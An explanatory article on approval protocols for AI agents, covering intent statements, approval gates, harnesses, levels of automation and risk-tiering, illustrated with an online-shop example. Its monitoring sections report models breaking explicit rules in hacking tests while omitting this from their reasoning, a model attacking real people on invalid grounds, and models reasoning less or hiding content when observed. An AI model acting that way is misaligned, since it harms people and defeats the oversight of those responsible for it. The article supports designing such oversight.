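# Approval Protocols for AI Agents: Stating Intent, Asking Permission, Acting and Reporting

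## What an approval protocol for AI agents is and where it comes from

An approval protocol is a fixed sequence of messages and states that an AI agent's action must pass through before and after it takes effect. The agent states what it intends, proposes a specific action, waits for a decision, acts through an interface it does not control, and reports what happened. Many people have seen a small version in the prompt that appears when a coding assistant is about to delete a file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the pause for a person's approval as the most common safeguard on agents that act for their users. The ideas behind approval protocols predate language models. They come partly from research on undersea robots in the 1970s and partly from attempts, around 2000, to standardise how computer programs make requests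 of one another.

### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

A language model on its own turns text into more text. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are pieces of software that let it look something up or change something, such as a program that searches an inbox or cancels an order. Researchers define "agent" differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the word for the whole system, including the software around the model. When discussing approval, it helps to separate the model from that software, because the model proposes actions and the software holds them back.

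A tool call is a structured request by the model to run one operation with its arguments, such as "cancel order" with the order number and the amount to refund. The call changes nothing until a program called the harness reads it, passes it to the shop's order system and returns the answer to the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness's core as a loop in which the model receives a view of the current state and chooses an action, the harness runs it through a tool, and the model sees the result and revises its plan. The harness also limits steps, cost and time so that the loop doesn't run forever. Since every call goes through the harness, developers can also add a gate, a point in the software where the harness stops a call and waits for a person.

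A chatbot has less need of an approval protocol because nothing happens after it answers until a person reads the answer and acts on it. With an agent, people lose this chance to catch a mistake unless somebody builds it back in. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of public templates on the automation platform n8n, illustrates the difference with email. When a workflow saves the model's reply as a draft, a person still has to send it, but some workflows send the reply directly, without human review. The study also separates workflows with a human approval step from those where only a programmed condition controls whether the model's output reaches the outside world.

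Mistakes also become harder to undo. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) discusses robots, where a collision or a dropped object leaves damage that no software can reverse. Agents that work only with software face a milder version of this problem. They can't unsend an email, and a shop may be unable to restore a cancelled order if another customer has since bought the last item in stock.

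Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from its capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and let a weak one run unattended on a simple task.

### The cycle in one example

In an imaginary online shop for household goods, an AI agent checks new orders each afternoon before the warehouse starts packing at five. The shop's owner is the operator, meaning the person the agent acts for and who answers for what it does. Today two orders look like duplicates. Order 1042 is for a kettle, and the same customer ordered the same kettle four minutes earlier. Order 1063 is for a desk lamp, and its customer had already bought that lamp in the morning.

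The agent begins with an intent statement, in which it declares what it means to achieve and why. For example, it might state that it wants to remove accidental duplicate orders before packing, so that no customer pays twice for one purchase. The operator then knows the goal in advance. If the shop had a two-for-one offer that week, the operator could cancel the task before looking at any orders.

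The intent statement also helps the operator assess later requests, because an action can be hard to judge on its own. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user wants an outside auditor to receive summary totals only, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, but the agent has built the file from raw invoice rows. Their interface therefore repeats the user's original restriction word for word and shows the file's history beside the request. An intent statement adds the agent's reading of the task, which the operator can compare with what they asked for.

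The agent next makes its proposals, each of which is one specific action with its arguments. Here it makes two: cancel order 1042 and refund £40, and cancel order 1063 and refund £25. Separate proposals let the operator approve one and reject the other, which a single request to "cancel today's duplicates" would not allow.

The harness holds both calls at the gate until a reviewer approves or refuses each one. The reviewer could be a colleague or another program, but in this shop it is the operator. The operator approves the kettle cancellation and refuses the other, because the lamp customer phoned at lunchtime to say that the second lamp was a present for her sister. Nobody entered the phone call in the order system, so the agent could not have learned of it from the orders. This step gives the operator a veto, although people do not always use it well. In the study by Hossain and colleagues,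 participants with a conventional approval prompt approved 66 of 120 requests that they should have refused.

The harness passes the approved call for the kettle to the order system and discards the call for the lamp. This works only if the agent has no password to the order system and no other route to it. The harness then serves as a controlled interface, the only route by which the agent's actions can reach the outside world. Software enforces this restriction, since an instruction to the model would not be enough. This lets the operator contain the model's mistakes. If the model misreads the refusal and tries to cancel the lamp anyway, the call arrives at the gate with no approval attached, and the lamp stays on the packing list.

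The order system confirms that order 1042 has been cancelled and £40 refunded. The agent tells the operator this and adds that order 1063 still stands. The harness separately logs the proposals, the decisions, the call and the confirmation. Both accounts are result reports, but the harness's log is the better record because an agent can mistake a request that timed out for one that succeeded. Hossain and colleagues avoid this problem by building their record from tool events that a separate program captures, never from the agent's description of what it did. The record should also include the refusal, because without it the agent could propose the same lamp again on its next run.

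### Levels of automation: consent and veto

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their sensors and mechanical arms. Fully autonomous robots for this work were not yet feasible. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) recounts that the two engineers suggested levels of automation to gain some of the benefits of full autonomy. Their original table ran to three pages, but later writers mostly use a condensed list of ten levels that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The right-hand column below applies this list to the kettle.

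| Level | What the computer does | With order 1042 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator finds the duplicate and cancels it |
| 2 | Offers every alternative | The computer lists all open orders and the options for each |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | It lists the orders that look like duplicates |
| 4 | Suggests one | It suggests cancelling order 1042, and the operator does so |
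| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It cancels the order once the operator says yes |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It cancels the order at half past four unless the operator objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It cancels the order and sends a note |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The operator finds out by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it so decides | The operator may never find out |
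| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | It cancels the order whatever the operator wants |

The approval cycle sits at level 5. It differs from level 6 in what happens when the operator does nothing, though the two may look similar because the operator can still stop a cancellation at level 6. If the operator is away all afternoon, both orders stay in place at level 5, so the customer who clicked twice receives two kettles and the shop pays for a return. At level 6 the computer cancels both orders, and the other customer's sister gets no lamp. Acting unless vetoed therefore seems best suited to actions that are easy to reverse, or to cases where delay does more harm than error.

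It also needs someone to watch. Johnson and colleagues point to the longer description of level 6, in which the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". This implies that the human follows the computer's activity as it happens and has a way to stop it, but the table lists no stop function.

Current harnesses use several of these arrangements. Zhou and colleagues describe approval before the action, review afterwards (which is close to level 7), and escalation triggers. With escalation triggers, the agent runs freely until it meets a specified risk, such as an irreversible operation, then stops and waits for a person.

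Some of the criticism of the ten levels also applies to agents. Sheridan and Verplank's title limited the table to "a single elemental decisive step", and Johnson and colleagues object that later researchers applied it to whole systems. An agent that takes hundreds of steps has no single level. The shop's agent, for example, reads orders without asking but cancels them only with consent. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels run steadily from less autonomy to more. A machine that only fetches the options can leave some out, and a person with no other source will not know what is missing. Approval has the same weakness, because the operator can stop the agent from cancelling the lamp order but cannot rule on a duplicate that the agent failed to notice.

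Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the single scale because it leaves no room for designs that combine high automation with high human control. Approval is arguably an attempt at such a design, since the agent does all the searching and comparing and the operator makes the decision.

Feng and colleagues base their more recent scale on the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their "operator" is a user who directs the work at all times, which is narrower than the word's use above. Approval appears at two levels of the scale. At the lowest, the agent may suggest actions but carries out none until the user approves. At the fourth, it asks for approval only in specified risky situations. The approval step can be the same at both levels, but a smaller share of actions goes through it at the fourth. *TrustX Agent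 Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organisation's own agents by risk, adopts these five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

### The FIPA protocols

The levels of automation assign decisions and actions to a person or a machine, but they do not specify what messages the two exchange. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit association of companies and universities, worked on specifying messages for software agents, which at the time did not use language models. A preliminary version of its Request Interaction Protocol dates from August 2000 (FIPA, 2001), and the final standard is dated December 2002 (FIPA, 2002).

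In the protocol, an initiator sends a *request* to a participant. The participant answers with *refuse*, which ends the exchange, or *agree*, which it may leave out if the action is very quick. After agreeing, it must send *failure*, *inform-done* to report completion, or *inform-result* to report both completion and the results. The initiator gives the exchange a globally unique identifier, which both sides attach to every message so that an agent can tell parallel exchanges apart and look back over old ones. Either side may reply *not-understood* at any point. The initiator may also send *cancel*, and the participant then reports whether the cancellation worked.

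FIPA's protocol already contains much of an approval protocol, including the compulsory report at the end, although current systems use other message formats. The main difference is that FIPA's participant agrees to do something itself, while the shop's operator agrees to something the harness will do at the agent's request. There must therefore be a guarantee, called binding, that the harness runs the same cancellation the operator saw. A two-party protocol has less need of binding.

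FIPA acknowledged that the standard does not address the effects of cancelling an action, messages that arrive out of step, abnormal endings, or one protocol running inside another. It also includes no means of making an agent comply. Other work on multi-agent systems did address enforcement. Qin and colleagues trace their design partly to Law-Governed Interaction, in which an external mechanism enforces the rules of an exchange instead of relying on each agent's program to obey them. They also cite a distinction between sanctioning, which penalises a forbidden action after it occurs, and regimentation, which blocks it beforehand, as an approval gate does.

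### What a fixed sequence adds

An operator could try to get the same cycle through conversation alone. The agent's instructions would read "always ask me before you cancel an order", the agent would ask in a chat message, and the operator would type a reply. This may usually work, but the model has to judge whether an action counts as a cancellation, whether it has already asked, and what the reply means. Suppose the agent lists both orders and the operator writes "yes, that one was an accident, but check the other". The operator has approved one cancellation without naming the order, and may or may not have permitted the second once the agent has checked.

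In a fixed protocol, the harness keeps a separate record for each proposal, with a state such as proposed, approved, refused, done or failed. It allows only certain changes of state. A proposal can move to done from approved, but not from proposed or refused, so the order of the steps does not depend on the model's judgment. Zhou and colleagues describe the general technique, in which the harness converts the model's free text into structured objects, checks them against permissions and the current state, and rejects or revises whatever does not fit. They argue that without this conversion, small variations in wording can lead to large differences in what the system does.

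A program can also check and log each change of state. Before the operator sees the kettle proposal, the harness can confirm that order 1042 exists and that the refund does not exceed the price. A month later, an accountant can search the log for cancellations without a matching approval; with a chat transcript, the accountant would have to read and interpret the conversation. The harness can guarantee that a decision comes before a cancellation, but judging whether order 1042 is a duplicate still depends on the agent's reading of the orders and the operator's knowledge of the customers, and either can be wrong.

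Zhou and colleagues argue mainly from how systems are built. Qin and colleagues offer measurements, though from simulated robots, which are quite different from a shop's order system. They moved permission checks, monitoring and recovery out of the agent and into a separate layer of software. Across 1,000 randomised trials, this layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Rival methods that only checked actions beforehand did equally well at this, but they detected none of the violations that arose during execution, while the separate layer detected 61.3%. If this carries over to software agents, a careful approval decision will still miss whatever goes wrong afterwards, and the operator will depend on the execution and reporting steps to find out.

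## How an agent states its intent

The shop agent's statement about duplicate orders gives a goal and a reason, but it omits which orders the agent may act on, what it must leave alone and what counts as finished. A fuller intent statement includes these too. Developers can have the agent write the statement as free text, a plan, a structured record or a description of the end state. The format largely determines how much of the statement software can check.

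### Four forms of statement

Free text is the easiest form for a busy owner to read, and it can include considerations that no one anticipated when designing a form, but programs handle it badly. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and compared the move each model announced with the move it made. A simple program that searched two models' free text for phrases such as "should raise" found a conflict in 22% and 26% of the decisions it could read. When Wang read the move from a separate labelled line that the models had to fill in, the figure fell below 2%. Most of the apparent conflicts were errors by the program, which had picked out moves that a model mentioned only to reject.

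A step-by-step plan is easier to edit because the operator can strike out a step or add one. The shop's agent might propose to list today's orders, find pairs with the same customer and item, then cancel and refund the later order in each pair. But the agent writes this plan before it has looked at the orders, so the steps have to be general. This plan would also cancel the second lamp, which the customer ordered for her sister.

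A structured record splits a statement of intent into fields with fixed meanings. In *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a proposed operating system for agents, an agent must submit a record called a Manifest before it starts. The Manifest lists what the agent may read, where it may write, which network addresses and tools it may use, and at which points a person must confirm. The system then builds only the functions the Manifest lists, so an agent that has not declared network access has no function for reaching the network. Zhao and colleagues present this as an architecture, not a tested product. They also assume in their security analysis that the Manifest comes from a trusted source, so somebody other than the agent has to vet it.

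The last form describes what must be true when the agent has finished, and the agent chooses how to get there. In the kettle example, order 1042 must be cancelled, the customer must have £40 back, and her earlier kettle order must still be open.

### Intent and proposal in Cognitive Admission Control

These forms can be combined. He and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Admission Control*, put a desired end state inside a structured record. They designed their system for agents that change infrastructure such as databases, where software decides whether to let a proposed action through. They define an intent as three fields:

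*i* = ⟨goal, scope, constraints⟩

A proposal *q* contains the intent and adds the details of one action:

*q* = ⟨*i*, *a*, params, scope, principal, *s*ᵥ, constraints⟩

Here *a* is the operation and *s*ᵥ is the version of the system's state that the agent used when it wrote the proposal. The table shows the value of each field for the kettle.

| Field | What it holds | For order 1042 |
|---|---|---|
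| Goal, in the intent | The outside state the agent should bring about | No accidental duplicate is left when packing starts at five |
| Scope, in the intent | The targets the task may touch | Today's unpacked orders |
| Constraints, in the intent | Limits on the whole task | Cancel only the later order of a pair; never refund more than the customer paid |
| Operation (*a*) | The tool operation | Cancel and refund an order |
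| Parameters | Its arguments | Order 1042, £40 |
| Scope, in the proposal | The targets of this action | Order 1042 alone |
| Principal | The responsible party | The shop's owner, through the agent's account |
| State version (*s*ᵥ) | The state the agent assumed | The order list as it stood at 3.40 pm |
| Constraints, in the proposal | Limits on this action | Refund to the original card |

Scope and constraints appear twice, once for the task and once for the action, so a program can check that the action falls within the task. If the agent proposed to cancel an order from last week, the program would reject the action as out of scope before the owner had to read anything. The state version matters because the owner may not answer until half past four, and order 1042 may have changed by then. If it has, software can refuse to act on an approval based on the old list.

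None of the fields holds the agent's reasoning. He and Yu allow an agent to gather evidence for its proposal, but separate software determines what evidence the action needs and whether the agent has supplied it. In their example, an agent wants to promote a backup database to replace the main one. It needs proof that the backup is up to date and separate proof that the old main database can no longer accept changes. Repeating the first measurement doesn't meet the second requirement, however much reasoning the agent adds. For the kettle, the owner might require an entry from the order system that shows two identical orders from one account.

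### Approving a plan or an end state

An operator who approves a plan approves a procedure, but usually cares about the result. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, call the intended procedure plan intent and the intended result state intent. They point out that a step can run without error and still miss the intended outcome or damage a neighbouring record. Suppose the shop's system has merged the two kettle orders into one parcel, and cancelling either order cancels the parcel. The agent cancels order 1042 and refunds it, and the owner has approved both steps. Both calls return a success message, but the customer gets no kettle.

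Yang and colleagues represent a task by three states instead. The desired state lists what the agent should change, the preserved state lists what it must not disturb, and the observed state is what the applications currently show. For the kettle, the cancellation and the £40 refund are desired, while the earlier kettle order and order 1063 belong under preserved. The task counts as validly completed only if

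(observed ⊨ desired) ∧ (observed ⊨ preserved)

where ⊨ means "satisfies". With the merged parcel, the first condition holds and the second fails, because the earlier kettle order is no longer open. The check finds the damage even though nobody foresaw how it would happen.

Their benchmark gives this some support. On 36 tasks that ran across several applications, an agent built around end states met every applicable requirement in 21, compared with 17 for an agent that planned first and 18 for one that acted directly. All three used the same underlying model. The planning agent sometimes altered neighbouring form fields when it revised its plan. But a difference of four tasks is small, and Yang and colleagues derived the task types from their own system's design. Their system also used a separate model to check fresh screenshots, so the end-state description may not explain all of the improvement.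 The end-state agent took about three times as long as the planning agent.

They also showed 37 people recorded agent runs, once through their end-state interface and once through a chat window. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with the interface and 4.63 with chat, and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. But their interventions were no more successful with the interface. In each condition, 12 of 35 scored interventions were correct at the point where the participant stepped in, so the higher trust is a reason for caution. The study didn't compare the interface with an approved plan, so it doesn't show whether people judge end states better than plans.

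An end-state description also has gaps, because it protects only what someone thought to list and omits the steps the agent will take. The shop's agent could leave every order correct and still have emailed forty customers to ask whether they had meant to order twice. A plan would have shown the owner those emails in advance, so there is a case for asking for both a plan and an end-state description.

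### Do agents do what they state?

Whatever form the statement takes, the agent writes it, and may leave something out, misread its instructions, or give a reason that had little to do with what produced the action. Experiments have measured several of these inaccuracies, and statements seem to be most accurate when they concern the very next action.

Wang's poker results are the most encouraging. When models stated their move on the labelled line, it contradicted the move they made in 0.7% of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The exact figures may not carry over to newer models, or to agents with dozens of tools, since a poker player has only a few possible moves. Still, an agent that declares "cancel order 1042" as its next call will probably make that call.

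Agents follow longer plans much less reliably. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans, then gave each plan to an ordinary agent loop that chose one action at a time. A program checked whether the agent carried out the declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. Depending on the model and the benchmark, agents kept to the plan in 12% to 45% of runs on simulated household tasks, recorded web tasks and software repairs, and in 42% to 68% on a fourth benchmark, WebArena. On the recorded web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73% of its shortest plans but only 6% of those with more than ten steps.

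Departing from a plan is not always a fault, because an agent learns things as it works. Still, Oota and colleagues found that success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 92% when they replaced the ordinary loop with software that enforced the declared type of plan. But the type that did best there runs several candidate plans and keeps the best result, so closer adherence to the plan can't explain the whole gain. A shop that can cancel an order only once couldn't use that type. Approving a ten-step plan therefore gives an operator little assurance about the seventh step unless software enforces the plan.

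The agent's stated reasons are less reliable than its announcements. Wang had the models write down their estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in the hand, the rule they were applying and their decision. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning against a threshold of about 17%. Its own rule required a raise, but it only called, on the grounds that the hand was "marginal". Misapplied rules made up a third of the errors that Wang could classify for Haiku and 8% of those for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Nearly all of Haiku's misapplications were too cautious, which suggests a systematic habit that was not apparent from its stated rule. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut such cases from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

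Newer models sometimes leave the action a reviewer most needs to know about out of their written reasoning. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes hacking exercises in which a range of models were given explicit rules. Every model tried to break the rules some of the time. The models often did not discuss the forbidden action in their written reasoning, and when asked afterwards they described it as wrong less than half the time. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for these actions, because it decides case by case how much to write. AISI does not assume that the models meant to deceive, and some may have misunderstood the rules, but in either case a reviewer who relies on the written reasons can miss the violation.

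An agent can also state a reason that is invalid. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5, during an AISI test, tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In simulated repeats, the model frequently gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An everyday approval request could contain the same kind of error. "These are test orders" would be a good reason to cancel orders, but the agent could be wrong that they are tests.

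### Why monitoring is getting harder

An operator can check an agent's statement of intent by reading the reasoning the model writes while it works, which is separate from its messages to the operator. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI) describes this as effective for detecting misbehaviour but possibly fragile as training methods change and models grow. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) gives evidence that the fragility is real. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening,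 some faster than AISI had anticipated.

Part of the explanation is that models need to write down less of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much without writing anything down could also decide which orders are duplicates without leaving a record of how.

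Written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable record. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Models also take account of being observed. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote markedly less reasoning once told that a program was monitoring them. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for tasks that require long reasoning, but its researchers see no sign of the trend reversing by itself, according to 凤凰网科技.

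### Comparing the statement with the action

All this is a strong objection to treating an intent statement as evidence of the agent's motives, but a much weaker one to using it as a commitment. A homeowner can hold a builder to a written quote without knowing why the builder offered that price. Similarly, once the owner has accepted "today's unpacked orders, later of each pair, no refund above the price paid", the harness can compare every later call with those limits. This check doesn't need access to the model's reasoning, and it works equally well if the stated reason was invented. The harness must store the accepted statement where the agent can't rewrite it, or the agent could adjust the commitment to fit the action.

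Such a comparison finds several kinds of mismatch. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), a study of how similarly different models use tools, sorts them in a way that carries over to the shop:

- The agent declares one tool and calls another, for example by deleting the customer's account when it had announced a cancellation.
- It calls the right tool with different arguments, such as order 1024 in place of 1042.
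- It announces a call and never makes it, so the warehouse packs the second kettle.
- It makes a call that it never declared, such as changing a delivery address.

The third kind is harder to detect than the others because a missing call never reaches the gate. The harness can detect it only after the agent finishes its turn or a deadline passes.

The declared scope and constraints are a better basis for an automatic check than the plan, because an agent can often change its steps without violating them. If the harness instead compared each run with the declared order of steps, it would interrupt most runs on three of the four benchmarks, going by the figures from Oota and colleagues. Many of those interruptions would be for harmless changes.

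Comparing the statement with the action cannot reveal an error that both share. *PACT* (2026), a study of agents that operate a screen, describes a model that was told to turn on location access when the switch was already on. The model misread the switch as off, planned to click it, and clicked it. The action matched the plan, but it turned location access off. In the shop, the proposal to cancel order 1063 is just as consistent. It is correct that the order is from today, that it is the later of a matching pair, and that the customer paid £25, but only the owner knows about the sister.

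He and Yu tested a version of this problem with simulated database failures. A controller that checked only the agent's permissions and the fixed limits in its proposal allowed all 390 actions, and 180 of them caused harm, typically because the backup database was out of date or offline. He and Yu built such faults into the scenarios, so the results don't show how often they occur in practice. But the results do show that a proposal can satisfy every limit it declares and still rest on false assumptions about the world. Checking the current state would catch the outdated backup, but not the problem with the lamp.

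Sequences of actions cause a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues warn that an agent can combine several permitted operations into an effect that nobody authorised. For example, it might read an internal source, summarise it and write a report that exposes confidential data, even though each call on its own matches the declared intent. Their design therefore labels data with its source and checks those labels when the data leaves the system.

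Comparing an agent's actions with its statement can only be as strict as the statement itself. If the agent had declared only that it would "tidy up today's orders", then cancelling the lamp, merging two parcels or refunding every customer would all have matched. Narrower statements catch more unintended actions, but they also stop the agent more often when it meets something the statement doesn't cover, and each stop takes the owner's time.

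## Which actions need approval

The shop's agent may read several hundred orders before it proposes to cancel one, and an owner who had to approve every reading would have little time for other work. A gate therefore usually allows some actions at once, sends others to a reviewer and blocks the rest. In the shop, it could allow the agent to read today's orders, require approval for each cancellation and block the deletion of customer accounts. Each of these is a standing rule, which the owner sets in advance for a whole class of actions.

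Some schemes add a tier between letting an agent act freely and requiring approval. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, has agents carry out medium-risk actions while keeping the operator informed. It reserves approval for high-risk or irreversible actions. AWS also recommends that software enforce the tiers before the agent can act, rather than only documenting them.

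### Criteria for sorting

Most schemes consider how easily an action can be reversed. A refund is harder to reverse than a cancellation, for instance, because the customer has to agree to pay again. Reversal also depends on someone noticing the mistake in time.

The size of the possible loss matters too. A mistaken £4,000 refund is no harder to reverse than a £40 one but does far more damage. The loss also grows with the number of records an action affects, so a wrong price on everything the shop sells costs it more than a wrong price on one kettle.

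Effects on other people need separate treatment, because the owner can accept a loss on behalf of the shop but not on behalf of a customer. An agent that edits the owner's private notes can do little harm to anyone else, but one that emails customers can harm them.

An action that changes nothing can still be risky if it involves sensitive data. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) therefore labels data sensitivity separately from action type, so reading a bank record counts as both a read and access to financial information. Similarly, He and Yu do not treat read-only operations as automatically low-risk, since they can disclose information or slow down a busy system.

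The agent's own uncertainty is the hardest criterion to use. An agent that can't tell whether two orders are duplicates has good reason to ask, but it may also be confident and wrong, as with the lamp. He and Yu accept a model's confidence as evidence only if the policy explicitly defines and justifies that use. A cautious owner might let the agent ask extra questions when it is unsure, but never let it skip a required one because it is confident.

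Unusual behaviour can also trigger a request for approval. In a companion to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe four triggers from a Singapore government framework: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and user-defined boundaries. If the shop's agent usually proposes two cancellations a day, forty in one afternoon would be an outlier even if each looked ordinary.

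These criteria don't produce an obvious ranking of actions. A £25 refund is small but hard to reverse, while a price change across the whole catalogue is large but easy to undo if someone spots it quickly. He and Yu's system scores each action on six aspects of risk, including severity, irreversibility and uncertainty. They accept that it can't always rank two actions. Whoever writes the policy has to decide which aspect matters more.

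### The worst-case-loss rule

For the decision about whether an action needs special scrutiny, He and Yu use a single number, the worst loss that the action could cause. They call a proposal *q* consequential when

sup Loss(*x*, *y*) ≥ τ, over all *x* ∈ γ(*s*) and *y* ∈ Post(*q*, *x*)

Here *s* is the software's snapshot of the system, and γ(*s*) is the set of real situations that fit that snapshot. Post(*q*, *x*) contains every result the action could have in situation *x*. "Sup" means the upper limit of the losses across all these situations and results, and τ is the policy's threshold.

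Suppose the snapshot shows two separate orders for the same kettle. The owner might put the loss from cancelling at £0 if the second order is an accident, £15 if the customer wants two kettles, and £60 if the shop's system has merged the orders into one parcel without updating the list. With a threshold of £50, the possible £60 loss makes the cancellation consequential, even if such a merger happens once a year.

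The rule doesn't account for how likely each situation is. This protects against rare disasters, but a developer who includes enough remote possibilities will push nearly every action over the threshold. If the developer forgets about merged parcels, they will put the worst loss at £15 and treat the cancellation as routine. He and Yu state that their system's guarantees don't cover misclassified actions, and they call for cautious classification or escalation when the possible results are unknown. In their system, an action over the threshold must meet stricter evidence requirements, which may include a person's approval.

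### CephMaestro: a risk table

*CEPHMAESTRO* (Esaulov and Wan, 2026) uses a simpler method for an agent that manages Ceph, software that spreads copies of data across many machines. The agent has 112 tools and can't write its own commands. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and ordinary software then looks up the tool's name in a table with four risk levels. The right-hand column below gives possible equivalents for the shop.

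| Risk | Storage commands | Policy | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Show health or status | Run at once | Read today's orders |
| Medium | Check stored data for errors, make a limited settings change | Log or confirm | Add a note to an order |
| High | Restart a service, shift data between disks | Require confirmation | Cancel an order |
| Critical | Delete, destroy or purge | Confirm and keep an audit record | Delete a customer's account |

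By default, only low-risk actions run without confirmation. Any action missing from the table counts as high-risk, so if a developer forgets to list one, the software asks for confirmation before running it. The software also stops after 20 actions in a session. It asks for confirmation of critical actions rather than refusing them, although an operator can add a list of actions to block.

The software adjusts an action's risk level for certain arguments. Changing a setting on a pool, a named section of the storage, is normally medium-risk. But if the change reduces the number of copies to one, the level rises to critical, because a single disk failure could then destroy the data.

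In tests, the software assigned the expected level to all 95 labelled actions and held all 37 high-risk cases for confirmation. No language model takes part in the classification, so the choice of model made no difference to it. This is a good result for the code, but it only shows that the software applies its developers' judgment consistently, because the labels were also theirs. If they had misjudged an operation, the table and the label could contain the same mistake. The agent also asked for some unnecessary confirmations, which Esaulov and Wan accept for the sake of caution.

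### KAIJU: comparing impact with permission

CephMaestro gives an action the same risk level whoever starts the task. Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, make the decision depend on the circumstances as well. Their gate combines three values:

- Scope is the list of tools that the agent may use. The operator's policy sets it and can cap the impact of individual tools.
- The intent level is the most serious kind of action that the current task allows. Whoever or whatever starts the task sets it: 0 for a routine scheduled job that only observes, 1 for a person who wants to change things, and 2 for an explicit override.
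- Impact is the seriousness of the call itself. The tool's author sets it: 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. It can vary with the arguments.

The model sets none of them. The gate lets a call through only if the tool is in scope and

impact(tool, arguments) ≤ min(intent level, cap for that tool)

In the worked example, a user asks the agent to delete a temporary file during a task at intent level 1. Deletion has an impact of 2, which exceeds the task's intent level, so the deletion never runs. In the shop, a scheduled check at level 0 could look for duplicate orders but not cancel them. If the owner started the task at level 1, the agent could cancel orders but not delete customer accounts.

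After these comparisons, the gate can consult an outside service about the particular resource. A drone's gate, for instance, could check whether a zone lies within its authorised airspace. If the service doesn't answer, the gate refuses the action. Apart from this check, KAIJU either allows or refuses each action. The person sets the intent level once, at the start of the task, and isn't asked to approve individual actions. This avoids many prompts, but the owner couldn't allow the kettle order to be cancelled and protect the lamp order, since both cancellations have the same impact.

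Guerin and Guerin argue that splitting authority this way prevents one compromised value from opening the whole gate. That works only if the other checks are strict enough. If a tool's author rates a deletion as 0, the deletion passes at every intent level, and only the scope list or the outside service can stop it. Their experiments measured speed and task completion, not how often the gate sorts actions correctly.

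### When the labels are wrong

Many agents get their tools and the descriptions of those tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. A tool's maker can label it with hints, for example that it only reads data or that its changes are destructive. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, requires the software on the user's side to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call.

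Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that a server can label a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. The standard treats tools without labels as tools that change things, may destroy data and reach outside systems. But many makers leave out the labels, and user-side software varies in how strictly it applies these assumptions. A warning label is still useful from an unknown maker, because the worst result of believing it is an extra prompt. A read-only label is riskier to believe, because its main use is to skip the prompt.

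Another option is to have a language model label the tools. Yan built such a classifier and tested it on 100 unfamiliar tools, chosen partly because they were ambiguous or high-stakes. It agreed with human annotators on the main type of action for 90% of them, but matched the full set of labels for only 69%. In a simulation on all 120 tools, rules that blocked a type of action missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped. Sending low-confidence cases to a person reduced this to 11%. Most of the remaining errors were labels the classifier had given with high confidence, so they were not sent for review.

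Yan's classifier also reads only a tool's name, description and expected arguments, not the arguments of a particular call, so it gives the same label to a refund of £4 and one of £4,000. Shell commands are even harder to label because they can run almost any program on a computer. KAIJU rates them by searching their text for patterns, which works only for patterns someone has anticipated.

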